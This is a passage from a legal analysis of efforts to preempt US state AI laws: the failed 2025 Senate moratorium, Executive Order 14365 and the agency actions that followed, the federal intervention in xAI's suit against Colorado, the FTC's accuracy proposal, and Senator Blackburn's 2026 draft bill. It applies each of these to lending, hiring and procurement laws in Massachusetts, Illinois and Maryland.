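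Massachusetts gained the most from the compromise. The exemption for "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" nearly repeats the wording of Chapter 93A, so nobody could plausibly have claimed that the pause covered the whole statute. The terms of the Earnest settlement would still have been open to challenge. A company could have called the inventory of training data disproportionate, since only lenders that use models need one. Massachusetts could have answered that it used the inventory to check that lenders obeyed the general rule. The compromise also protected "necessary documentation for enforcement", but those words follow the item on names and likenesses and may apply only to that item.

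The funding condition would have made that uncertainty matter even if Earnest never complained. Before signing the settlement, Massachusetts would have had to ask whether NTIA might object to its terms. The easiest way to protect the broadband grant would have been to take the $2.5 million and drop the requirements on models.

In Illinois, the pause would have covered only a small part of the Human Rights Act but put the whole grant at risk. A résumé ranker that discriminates may violate both the old ban and the AI subsection, so the state would have had good reason to enforce the old ban rather than the newer rules until the pause ended in July 2030. The list omitted civil rights, which probably made no legal difference because "such as" introduces examples, but the omission gave employers an argument that drafters could have prevented by adding "civil rights."

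Maryland's position still depended on the disputed phrase "entered into interstate commerce". The exception for laws that streamline procurement would not have helped much, even with the compromise's slightly broader wording. Maryland's AI Governance Act adds assessments and conditions to purchasing, so it is hard to describe its main purpose as making purchases quicker.

The broadband money would have made a greater difference to Maryland than to the other two states. Under the House ban, Maryland's agencies could have kept rejecting risky products by choice. Under the grant, a federal official could have asked whether a rejection made under the Act counted as enforcing it. The contract terms might also have conflicted with the Act. A Maryland agency spending part of the new money itself might have found that the cheapest federal contract was for a system whose vendor would not supply the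 documents that the state's AI policy requires.

### Blackburn's withdrawal and the vote

The agreement lasted about a day. Axios (2025) reported that objections quickly centered on the burden language, and Blackburn's office confirmed that the deal was off. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* quotes her statement that the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She wanted Congress to pass federal laws on children's safety and online privacy before it blocked state ones. WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states* quotes Cruz as saying that President Trump had called the agreement "terrific" and that "outside interests" had opposed it. PBS reported that a majority of Republican governors had written to Congress opposing the provision.

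Blackburn and Cantwell then offered an amendment whose only instruction, as the U.S. Senate printed it, was "Strike section 40012." The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 at 4:24 a.m. on July 1, 2025, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting no, according to the Senate Daily Press Gallery (2025). The amendment removed both the pause and the $500 million.

The margin exaggerates the Senate's opposition to preemption. Cruz himself voted for the amendment after withdrawing the compromise that he said could have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support (Communications Daily, *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline*, 2025). By then, senators who favored a pause had no agreed text to defend, and the version still in the bill had been rewritten several times in less than four weeks.

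## The December 2025 executive order on state AI laws

In mid-November 2025, less than five months after the Senate struck the moratorium, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said that Republican leaders were trying to revive it through the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual bill to which members of Congress often attach unrelated measures. President Trump endorsed the plan in a post, calling for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called it a poison pill.

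The sponsors had still not published their text when Bullock wrote about it on November 24, so states had no definition or operative verb to compare with their own laws. He guessed that it would resemble the House moratorium. A defense bill, unlike a budget bill, needs enough Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, which at the time meant seven Democrats. Bullock thought no moratorium could win their votes unless it came with federal AI rules, and the attempt failed.

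The White House had meanwhile prepared to act without Congress. A draft executive order leaked on November 19, and Trump signed the final version, Executive Order 14365, on December 11. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directs federal officials to find state AI laws they consider too burdensome and to discourage those laws through lawsuits, grant conditions and agency statements.

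### Why an order cannot preempt state law

The Supremacy Clause covers the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, but not executive orders. An executive order instructs the officials who work under the president, and it gives them no power beyond what Congress or the Constitution already supplies. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, notes that even the leaked draft of the order did not purport to preempt anything. A federal agency can sometimes preempt state law by regulation, but generally only where Congress has authorized it.

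Section 3 of the order directs the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order suggests arguing that existing federal regulations preempt a state law or that the law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce.

The commerce argument relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, a limit on state power that courts infer from Congress's authority over interstate trade. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had promoted the argument in September 2025, and Bullock thinks it would fail against the best-known state AI laws. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court indicated that a state law usually survives unless it purposely favors local businesses over outsiders. Supporters of the argument prefer *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets a court strike down an even-handed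 law if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The Arizona order at issue in *Pike* would have required growers to pack Arizona cantaloupes in the state, to enhance the growers' reputation rather than to protect safety. To strike down a state AI safety law under that test, a judge would have to decide that the law's safety benefits were small, which Bullock regards as a policy choice for legislators. He concedes that a state could lose if, for example, it put heavy duties on outside developers and exempted its own.

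Few federal regulations deal with AI, so the argument that existing regulations preempt state laws has little support. Section 6 of the order seeks to add a regulation by directing the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcast services, to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Bullock doubts that the FCC has the authority, because precedent puts AI systems outside both of the main categories of service that its statute covers. Lawrence Spiwak, who strongly supports preemption, reached the same conclusion and called the attempt "Quixotic".

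### "State AI laws", with no definition of AI

The order refers to "State AI laws", "AI models" and "AI developers or deployers" but does not define artificial intelligence. Congress's 2020 definition does not automatically apply, because its opening words, "In this chapter", limit it to its own chapter of the U.S. Code (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. § 9401*), and the order does not cite it, unlike the six orders that Walker counted.

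A preemption provision that did not define AI would have a serious defect, since a court could not tell which state laws it preempted. The order can do without a definition because officials have to name a law before anything happens to it. Section 4 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to review state AI laws and publish the names of those it finds "onerous" and in conflict with the policy in section 2, which is to sustain US dominance in AI "through a minimally burdensome national policy framework". Almost any state duty adds some burden, so in practice the test is whether officials think the burden is too great.

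Section 4 adds two categories of law that the evaluation must include "at a minimum". The more novel one covers laws that require AI models "to alter their truthful outputs". The order's example is Colorado's 2024 ban on algorithmic discrimination, and it claims the ban "may even force AI models to produce false results".

It is hard to say what makes a prediction truthful. If a company trains a résumé ranker on past hires made by managers who favored men, the ranker may predict quite accurately whom those managers would have hired, but much less accurately who would do the job well. If a state law leads the company to correct the ranker, whether the new scores are less truthful depends on which of these two things they are supposed to predict, and the order does not specify which. A rule that required equal selection rates regardless of applicants' qualifications would fit the order's description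 better, because it could make the ranker less accurate by any measure.

The other category covers laws that may compel developers or deployers to disclose information "in a manner that would violate the First Amendment" or another part of the Constitution. Officials must therefore form a view on a constitutional question before any court has considered it. The law firm ZwillGen expected the likely targets to be bias testing, impact assessments and transparency rules. Impact assessments and transparency rules are forms of paperwork, so a state that required only documents and did not ban AI outright might still have been targeted.

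### Child safety, procurement and the limits of section 8

Section 8 requires two White House advisers to draft a legislative recommendation for Congress that would preempt state AI laws in conflict with the order's policy. The recommendation "shall not propose preempting otherwise lawful State AI laws" on child safety, state government procurement and use of AI, or infrastructure for AI computing and data centers (except generally applicable permitting reforms). The last item on the list, "other topics as shall be determined", lets officials add more subjects.

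The order's exceptions do not include consumer protection or civil rights. The White House said separately that it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, according to the Associated Press report *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026). That assurance is broader than the text of the order.

The order's carve-outs for areas such as child safety and state procurement restrict only what the advisers may propose to Congress. They are narrower than ZwillGen suggested when it described child safety as explicitly carved out from federal preemption efforts. Section 3 does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law, and section 4 does not keep a procurement law off the Commerce Department's list. Congress may also preempt state laws that the advisers do not recommend preempting. If officials ignored the carve-outs, no state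 could sue to enforce them, because section 9 provides that the order creates no rights against the government.

### Choosing laws one at a time

The House moratorium's definitions could cover a rule on car headlights, because the car might have AI lane-keeping. An official listing onerous AI laws by name will not include a headlight rule. Selecting laws by name therefore avoids most of the unintended coverage that came from phrases such as "data analytics" and "in whole or in part". States can check the published list for their laws, and judges do not have to decide whether a scorecard makes inferences.

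A state learns whether officials will list its law only after passing it. Legislators could compare a draft with the text of the House moratorium, even if lawyers disagreed about the result. Under the order, legislators have to predict how the Commerce Secretary will view the draft. Officials can also list one state's law and omit a nearly identical law in another state, and the order does not require them to explain the difference.

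Many federal agencies can choose which state laws to act against. Section 3 lets the task force challenge laws that Commerce has not listed, since the listed ones are included only "if appropriate". Under section 5(b), every federal agency is to consider withholding discretionary grants, which it has some freedom to award or refuse, from states whose AI laws conflict with the order's policy. Those laws include, but are not limited to, the ones that Commerce lists or the task force challenges. An agency that funds road research could therefore form its own opinion of a state's hiring law. Under the same clause, a state could lose a grant because the Justice Department had sued it, before any judge had ruled.

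Leaving AI out of a law's wording offers little protection when officials pick laws by subject, because they look at what the law is commonly understood to be about. Colorado's 2026 replacement law does not define an AI system, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) still calls it Colorado's "recently revised Artificial Intelligence Act" in its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

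Bullock argues that Congress should preempt narrow categories of state law one at a time, as problems appear, rather than settle the whole division of power over AI at once. He notes that the United States divided authority over aviation and electricity this way, and argues that a definition written ten years after the first electric homes could not have separated the licensing of electricians from the interstate sale of power. The order is also gradual and selective, but it has officials choose individual laws by a standard that they interpret themselves. Under Bullock's approach, Congress would publish each category, and states could legislate around it.

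### What the agencies had done by December 2026

The order set deadlines for most of its instructions. The table compares them with what followed.

| Section | Instruction | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Justice Department sets up the task force | January 10, 2026 | The attorney general's memo is dated January 9 |
| 4 | Commerce Department publishes its evaluation of state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Missed, with no public sign of a list since |
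| 5(a) | Commerce Department issues a notice on broadband grants | March 11, 2026 | No indication by mid-June that the administration had withheld money |
| 6 | FCC opens a proceeding on a disclosure standard | 90 days after Commerce identifies the laws | The period begins only when Commerce publishes |
| 7 | FTC issues a policy statement on truthful outputs | March 11, 2026 | Proposed on July 1 |
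| 8 | White House advisers draft a legislative recommendation | None | Published on March 20 |

The Justice Department's memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), went to all of the department's employees and repeats the order's complaint about 50 regulatory regimes. The department has since created another group with a similar name. According to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026), the new group coordinates the department's own criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, which is a different job from challenging state laws.

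The missing list matters most because other parts of the order depend on it. The law firm Jenner & Block noted in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) that Commerce had not released the list more than six weeks after the deadline. Without it, no state has an "onerous" law "identified pursuant to section 4", so the broadband penalty applies to no state and the FCC's 90 days do not start. According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), Colorado's is the only state AI law the order singles out, and states had to infer from that one example what else officials might object to.

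Commerce may have found the evaluation difficult to write. Publishing a list would give each named state something definite to challenge, and would disappoint people who wanted to get rid of a law it omitted. An unpublished list also has some deterrent value, since any state with an AI law might be on it. But the deterrent effect seems to have been weak. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Illinois legislators almost unanimously passed a bill that would require developers of large advanced models to hire independent auditors. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), an announcement from a technology industry group, describes bipartisan interest in the subject as late as December.

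The White House published its legislative recommendation, the "National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", on March 20, according to Proskauer's *What President Trump’s AI Executive Order 14365 Means for Employers* (2026). The Associated Press summarized it as urging Congress to preempt state AI laws that depart from the administration's regulatory approach, and to pass federal laws on children, intellectual property and free speech. Like section 4 of the order, the recommendation as summarized sorts state laws by whether they agree with federal policy. That test can guide an official who is selecting individual laws, but a court needs statutory text with a covered technology and an operative verb. Congress would therefore still have to supply the wording that had caused the disputes of 2025.

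### Half of the broadband money

Section 5(a) uses the same broadband program, BEAD, that the Senate had tried to use in June 2025. It requires a notice making states with listed laws ineligible for "non-deployment" funds, the part of their BEAD grants that they planned to spend on things other than building networks. Bullock puts these funds at more than $21 billion, about half the program and more than forty times the $500 million that the Senate offered. The order puts at risk money that Congress had already provided for the states, whereas under the Senate's final text a state could avoid the conditions by refusing the new money.

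The Senate's pause applied to a state that enforced a covered law, whereas section 5(a) refers to states "with" onerous AI laws, so a state that suspended enforcement might still be ineligible until it repealed the law. For other discretionary grants, section 5(b) offers an alternative to repeal, a binding agreement not to enforce the law while the grant runs.

It is doubtful that the Commerce Department could lawfully do this on the president's instruction. Bullock cites a closely similar case in which the Department of Transportation required states to help enforce immigration law as a condition of transport grants. In November 2025 a federal district court in Rhode Island held that the condition exceeded the department's authority under the grant statutes, was arbitrary, and violated the Constitution's Spending Clause. Bullock finds all three arguments at least somewhat plausible for the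 broadband money, since nothing in the BEAD statute appears to let the government withhold funds for reasons that have little to do with broadband. He declined to predict the result, and an appeal could change the Rhode Island ruling.

A state could win such a case and still lose years of funding while it waited. The pressure would also vary by state. Bullock quotes Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who observe that small conservative states with large rural populations need the money, while California and New York can afford to "just keep enforcing their tech laws". If so, the funding condition would have the most effect in the states least inclined to pass the laws it targets.

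### The suit over Colorado's law

On April 9, 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, in federal court to block the state's 2024 AI Act before it took effect. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims, including that the act violated free speech, burdened interstate commerce and denied equal protection. On April 24 the United States asked to join the case on xAI's side, and the judge agreed the same day. This was apparently the first time since the order that the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026).

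The government challenged Colorado's act under the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which limits how states may treat people differently by race or sex, rather than arguing that federal law preempts it. In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) objected that the act made companies prevent unintentional disparate impact while exempting discrimination meant to advance "diversity" or "redress historic discrimination". The department argues in its complaint that a company must monitor its system's results and correct the risk of unlawful differences between groups. Because some differences will inevitably appear, the department argues, a company that fears liability will adjust the system until they disappear, and the state will therefore have pressured it into taking race and sex into account.

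A court that accepted that reasoning would not need a definition of AI. The pressure the complaint describes has little to do with software, since an employer who fears liability for a written test with unequal results faces much the same pressure. The argument could therefore threaten older disparate-impact laws that no AI preemption provision would reach. One weakness in the argument is that the Colorado act required reasonable care, not equal results. Another is that a company can reduce a disparity without using race, for instance by dropping a variable that predicts little about the job. The objection to the diversity exemption is more specific to Colorado, and a legislature could answer it by deleting the exemption.

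The department could join the case in this way because xAI had made an equal protection claim. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the government a right to enter such a case if the attorney general certifies that it is of general public importance. The judge cited that statute, not the order. Jenner & Block noted that the department's announcement did not mention the task force, but the firm thought the order could well have led to the intervention. This may explain why the Associated Press wrote in June, seven weeks after the government joined the suit, that the White House had given no sign of enforcing the order in court.

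The law firm Baker Botts had expected a slower process, described in its *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force*, in which Commerce refers a law, the Justice Department sues, and a court grants an injunction. In Colorado, a magistrate judge paused enforcement of the 2024 act without a Commerce referral or an injunction, by approving a stay on April 27 that the parties had jointly requested. The stay bars the attorney general from enforcing the act, or opening an investigation, for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction that xAI has yet to request.

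The stay also covers any replacement enacted in the same legislative session, including the law that Governor Polis signed in May. xAI has until 28 days after the state finishes its rules under that law to file its motion. By mid-November 2026, the only later docket entry was an attorney's withdrawal. Colorado's new duties begin on January 1, 2027, and unless the court acts or the parties agree otherwise, the state's only enforcer will be unable to enforce them for a time. Colorado had its own reasons to accept the stay, since its governor had long criticized the 2024 act and legislators were about to replace it. No judge has decided whether the 2024 act or its replacement is valid.

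The department supported xAI again in August, in a federal lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on AI nudification technology, which produces fake nude images. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department filed a statement of interest, which gives the court the government's views. Such a ban is arguably one of the protective laws that the White House had said it would leave alone, so states would be unwise to rely on that assurance.

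### The FTC's theory of preemption

Section 7 directed the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs", which implies that it preempts some of them. The FTC (2026) published its proposal on July 1 by a vote of 2–0 and took comments until July 31. It considers a law like Colorado's "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

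Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC would treat a company as deceptive if it distorted its system's outputs toward an undisclosed objective instead of the one that users requested or reasonably expected. Under this argument, federal law would preempt a state law that requires such distortion, because a company could not obey both.

The FTC weakens its own case by conceding that a company may be able to avert the deception with truthful statements about its model's aims. The FTC attaches requirements to those statements, but a company that can meet them can obey both governments, which largely removes the conflict. The choice of Colorado as the example is also a problem, because by July the state had already repealed the law at the center of the proposal (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).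 The replacement mainly requires notices, explanations and human review, none of which obviously makes a model produce anything false.

ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) objects that the proposal misunderstands how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means. Developers constantly steer a chatbot's outputs, for example by training it to be polite, so it is difficult to identify an unsteered version to measure distortion against. The proposal is also new for the FTC, whose earlier AI work dealt largely with false claims about what products could do, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). Under President Biden, the FTC even suggested that selling a racially biased algorithm could be an unfair or deceptive practice, as Bullock recalls, but it never claimed that this preempted state law.

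An FTC policy statement generally cannot preempt state law by itself. Companies resisting a state's enforcement action would probably cite it to show a judge that the agency agrees with them. The judge would still have to find an actual conflict between the state and federal laws, and could reject the FTC's reading.

### The three test laws under the order

The order does not by itself stop Massachusetts, Illinois or Maryland from enforcing its laws. The table shows how much officials' choices could affect each law and whether section 8 excludes it from the legislative recommendation.

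| State law or duty | Risk that officials list or challenge it | On section 8's protected list? |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter 93A, used against unfair lending software | Low: it is not an AI law in any ordinary sense | No |
| Settlement terms on testing and documenting models | Some: they resemble the testing rules that critics expected the order to target | No |
| Illinois's general ban on job discrimination, used against a résumé ranker | Low under the order, higher if courts accept the equal protection argument | No |
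| Illinois's AI notice duty | Some: it is a required disclosure about AI | No |
| Illinois's ban on AI use that results in discrimination | High: it is the closest of these to Colorado's 2024 act | No |
| Maryland's rules on buying and using AI | Low in practice, though nothing forbids it | Yes |

An official searching state statutes for AI laws would pass over Chapter 93A, but might not pass over the attorney general's use of it against Earnest, because the settlement requires yearly fair lending tests of the lender's models. A lender in the same position could cite the FTC's proposal and argue that dropping a variable such as the Cohort Default Rate makes a score less accurate. Massachusetts could reply that its statute prohibits unfair and deceptive practices in nearly the same words as the federal statute, so the two are unlikely to conflict. It could add that a lender that tells applicants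 how it scores them has not deceived them.

Illinois faces the most risk. Its AI subsection holds employers responsible for discriminatory results, the feature of Colorado's act that the Justice Department attacked. But the subsection has no exemption for diversity, so half of the department's complaint would not apply. Employers, who count as "deployers" under the order, must also notify workers, but a short factual notice is unlikely to violate the First Amendment. If Commerce listed "the Illinois Human Rights Act" without specifying the subsection, the state would have to suspend its whole civil rights law to satisfy a grant agreement. Section 4 refers to "laws", not provisions, and leaves the drafter to decide whether to name the subsection.

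Maryland's policy is better protected under section 8 than under either 2025 moratorium. The phrase "State government procurement and use of AI" covers both its conditions on commercial products and its rules for systems that agencies build themselves, whether or not a product has entered interstate commerce. This protection applies only to the recommendation, however, and the order places no similar limit on grants. The policy requires vendors to provide technical documentation, and a federal agency that considered this a compelled disclosure could raise it when the state next applied for a discretionary grant.

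## Senator Blackburn's 2026 bill

On March 18, 2026, two days before the White House published its legislative recommendation, Senator Blackburn released a discussion draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. The draft runs to 291 pages in 17 titles. It combines new rules for AI companies with older bills such as the Kids Online Safety Act and the NO FAKES Act, which would give people rights over digital copies of their voices and faces. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) notes that Blackburn had criticized limiting state AI laws without a federal law in place. The draft would supply such a law.

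Several titles of Blackburn's discussion draft have their own clauses on state law, and most of these clauses affect only state rules that conflict with a federal one. A final section exempts generally applicable law from preemption. The draft has no clause that displaces state AI law as a whole, so it would not create the "one federal rulebook for AI" that Blackburn called for in her office's press release, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

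### The catastrophic-risk clause that disappeared

The *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, an outline that Blackburn's office published in December 2025, went further on frontier AI. Section 4 would have required the companies that train the most advanced models to manage catastrophic risks, publish transparency reports and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. It would also have preempted state laws "related to the regulation of frontier AI developers" in how they manage those risks.

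The outline used "related to," the broad phrase from the airline cases, but applied it to a narrow subject, the regulation of AI developers for catastrophic risk. A state ban on false advertising would still have applied to AI developers because it does not concern catastrophic risk, and a state rule on explosions at chemical plants would have stayed in force because it does not regulate AI developers. The law firm Jones Walker named digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a real person's voice or appearance, as the other subject on which the outline would have preempted state law.

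The March draft omits the clause on catastrophic risk. Title VI instead covers any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its developer would have to join a Department of Energy testing program before releasing it, or pay at least $1 million a day. Title VI has no preemption clause, so state laws on the most advanced models would remain in force unless they conflicted with the federal program. Because some of the federal testing would be classified, a company could not obey both governments if a state required developers to publish every test result. It could still obey the rest of the state's law.

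### How preemption by subject works

The table shows how the March draft treats state law on five subjects.

| Subject | What sets its boundary | Federal rule | State laws displaced | State laws kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children online (Title IV) | "Covered platform": a platform, game, messaging app or streaming service that minors are likely to use | Duty of care, parental tools, limits on addictive features | Those that conflict | Those that protect minors more |
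| Chatbots and minors (Title V) | "Artificial intelligence chatbot" | Age checks for all users, no AI companions for minors | None named | Those at least as protective |
| The largest AI systems (Title VI) | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Federal testing before release | None named | All that do not conflict |
| Harm from AI products (Title VII) | Congress's 2020 definition of AI | A federal right to sue developers and some deployers | Those that conflict | All others |
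| Digital replicas (Title XII) | A digital copy of a person's voice or visual likeness | A federal property right | Rights to sue over digital replicas | Earlier laws, and laws on sexually explicit or election-related replicas |

Under the House moratorium, a state law was at risk if it regulated anything that met one of three broad definitions. Under Blackburn's draft, a court would identify the state law's subject, find the federal rule on that subject, and compare the two. If Congress has written no rule on the subject, there is no conflict. New York City's hiring law, for example, requires audits for race and sex bias. Title VIII of the draft requires audits of some AI systems for discrimination based on viewpoint or political affiliation. The same hiring tool could undergo both kinds of audit.

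The general definition of AI matters much less under this method. Section 2 uses the 2020 definition, including its disputed sentence about models, but most of the subjects have their own definitions. A chatbot, for instance, must produce "new expressive content or responses not fully predetermined by the developer or operator" and accept open-ended input. The definition excludes a service that gives only contextualized replies and cannot discuss topics outside a narrow purpose, such as a bank's assistant that answers questions about accounts. Title V would not apply to the part of a state law that regulated such an assistant.

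A broad definition has little effect on state law when the preemption clause attached to it is narrow. Title IV of the bill defines an "algorithmic ranking system" to include processes derived from machine learning, statistical analysis "or other data processing", about as broad as the House's definition of an automated decision system. But section 441 preempts a state law "only to the extent that" it conflicts with the title, and it lets states enact greater protection for minors. New York's law on addictive feeds, which Haykel thought the 2025 moratorium might void, would very likely survive.

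The method is harder to apply to a product that falls under several titles. A companion app for teenagers with a messaging feature could be a covered platform, an AI chatbot and an AI product at once. Suppose a state held its developer liable whenever the app encouraged a minor to self-harm, even without proof that a safer design was possible. Section 505(e) would prevent Title V from affecting a state law that is "at least as protective of users of artificial intelligence chatbots". That section limits only Title V, so the developer could still argue that the state law conflicts with Title VII, which usually requires such proof.

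"At least as protective" also leaves open whether a judge should compare whole laws or single provisions. A state law that only required chatbots to give out a suicide hotline number would be less protective overall than Title V, which bans minors from AI companions, but more protective on that one point. The answer may not matter much, because Title V does not preempt weaker laws either, so a company could obey both the state law and Title V.

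### Product liability, the widest subject

Title VII has the broadest scope of any title in the table. Its "covered product" is anything that meets the 2020 definition of AI, and under section 702 the AI system may be part of other hardware or software. The harms the title covers include physical injury, financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress. A credit scorecard or a car with AI lane-keeping could give rise to a claim, and both are already subject to state law on negligence, defective products or unfair practices.

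Section 734 limits the overlap by providing that Title VII "supersedes State law only where State law conflicts with" it. A state law plainly conflicts with a federal one if a company cannot obey both, but courts also find conflicts where a state rule would frustrate Congress's purpose. A developer could argue that Congress struck a balance by making most plaintiffs prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, and that a state upsets this balance by letting them win without that proof. Unlike Title IV, Title VII has no sentence that permits stricter state rules.

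States would have a good answer in section 721, which bars developers from using contracts to unreasonably limit their liability "under this title or applicable State law". Congress would have no reason to protect state claims against such contracts if it expected the title to eliminate those claims. Section 711 could even make state law more powerful. It requires courts to treat a product as defective if it violates an applicable safety statute or regulation, and does not limit this rule to federal ones. A plaintiff could therefore try to use a violation of a state's AI safety law to win a federal case.

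### Voices, faces and the common law

Title XII, the NO FAKES Act, is the part of the March draft that would most clearly displace state law. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), it would create a federal property right in each person's voice and visual likeness and preempt state causes of action over digital replicas. A cause of action, or legal ground for suing, can come from judge-made law as well as from a statute.

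The bill's preemption provision can reach general state law even though its subject is narrow. In many states, people can sue an advertiser who uses their face without permission, a right that long predates AI. If the advertiser uses a computer-made double instead of a photograph, the same claim becomes one about a digital replica. Similarly, in *Riegel*, federal law preempted New York's general negligence law as applied to a catheter.

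Title XII's exceptions would prevent much of this. They preserve existing state laws, as well as state statutes on sexually explicit or election-related replicas. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 would therefore probably survive, although a later amendment might not count as existing law.

A state that adopted its first right of this kind after the cutoff would have to rely on section 1701, the saving clause for the whole Act. That section applies "notwithstanding any other provision" and keeps the Act from preempting any "generally applicable law", a category that includes common law and any "scheme of sectoral governance". A new right would have a strong claim to be generally applicable if it covered photographs and impersonators as well as AI copies, but not if it covered only AI copies.

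Section 1701 improves on earlier wording in two ways. Its opening words expressly give it priority, whereas the saving clause in *Morales* gave way to a specific preemption provision. It also omits the "undue or disproportionate burden" test that had undermined Blackburn's 2025 compromise with Cruz, so a general law would stay protected even if AI companies bore most of the cost.

The draft does not define "scheme of sectoral governance", but the phrase probably means the rules for one industry, such as insurance or medicine. If so, "generally applicable" cannot require a law to cover hundreds of industries, as the labor law in the California trucking case did. It would mean something closer to "not written specifically for AI".

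Read literally, section 1701 would also defeat parts of the draft. Section 721 makes some liability waivers unenforceable, but contract law is a body of common law, so a state whose contract law upheld such a waiver could claim that nothing in the Act displaces it. A court would probably avoid the literal reading because it leaves section 721 with so little effect, but the court would have to explain why the word "notwithstanding" does not require it.

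### Two provisions that affect general consumer law

Section 412 would require online platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors from harms such as eating disorders and sexual exploitation. Section 419, well away from the preemption clauses, would limit how state attorneys general could use that duty. A violation "shall not form the basis of liability" in a suit that a state attorney general brings under state law. Massachusetts, for example, could not argue that a platform had acted unfairly under Chapter 93A simply because it broke the federal duty, but it could still try to prove unfairness by the state's own standard. Massachusetts might also invoke section 1701, but a company could answer that section 419 only controls how states may use a federal rule and preempts no state law.

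Title III would have a larger effect in the opposite direction. Two years after enactment, it would repeal Section 230 of the Communications Act, which shields online services from most civil liability for what their users post, including liability under state law. The repeal would remove one of the main federal limits on suits under state law against technology companies, although the bill's sponsor presented it as a solution to the patchwork of state laws.

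### The three test laws under the March draft

None of the three laws would lose much, because the draft has no rule that takes the place of what they require.

| State law or duty | Closest federal rule in the draft | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter 93A, used against unfair lending software | Title VII, on harm from AI products | Enforceable: a general law |
| Settlement terms on testing and documenting models | Title VIII, on audits for political bias | Enforceable: a lender can comply with both |
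| Illinois's general ban on job discrimination, used against a résumé ranker | Title VII | Enforceable: a general law |
| Illinois's AI notice duty | None that covers notices to employees | Enforceable |
| Illinois's ban on AI use that results in discrimination | Title VII | Very probably enforceable |
| Maryland's rules on buying and using AI | Title XVI, on federal purchasing | Enforceable: Title XVI binds only federal agencies |

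Under the bill, Massachusetts would keep its own claim whether or not Earnest's hand-weighted scorecard counts as AI. If it does, a borrower might also gain a federal claim.

An Illinois employer's best argument for preemption would come from section 712. Under that section, a company that merely licenses an AI product is not liable under the federal title "solely by reason of ownership or use", while the Illinois subsection makes employers responsible for the results of the AI they use. The employer could argue that Congress chose to put responsibility on developers. But section 712 protects such a company only from liability "for a violation of section 711", which is a federal claim, so it is hard to see a conflict with the Illinois law.

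Maryland's procurement rules would stand, but its agencies could face new lawsuits. Title VII applies to any "person" who operates an AI product and defines "person" to include "any government entity". An agency that substantially modified a purchased system could be liable as if it were the developer, although the Constitution generally protects states from private suits for damages.

### What supporters and critics made of its scope

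Supporters described the draft as much broader than it is. In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a collection of endorsements from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, the conservative activist Mike Davis praised the draft as "a single, constitutional framework" in line with the president's policy of ending the "50-state patchwork". Blackburn's article, *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), compares technology companies with the makers of planes and coffee pots, who have a duty to make their products safe. That comparison is a good argument for a federal duty of care but a weak one for a single rulebook, because people hurt by a coffee pot usually sue under state law.

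The law firm Barnes & Thornburg read the draft more cautiously. It warned clients not to assume that they could drop their state compliance programs, because many state laws on bias audits and transparency might survive under the saving clause, section 1701. The warning is sound, but those laws would survive mainly because no title of the bill displaces them. The saving clause is a weaker reason, because it covers "generally applicable" laws and a law that singles out AI probably does not qualify.

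Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) also found the draft's preemption narrower than the White House recommendation. The White House wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to bar states from regulating AI development. That recommendation would probably preempt a state safety law for model developers, whereas Blackburn's draft would leave most of the law in force.

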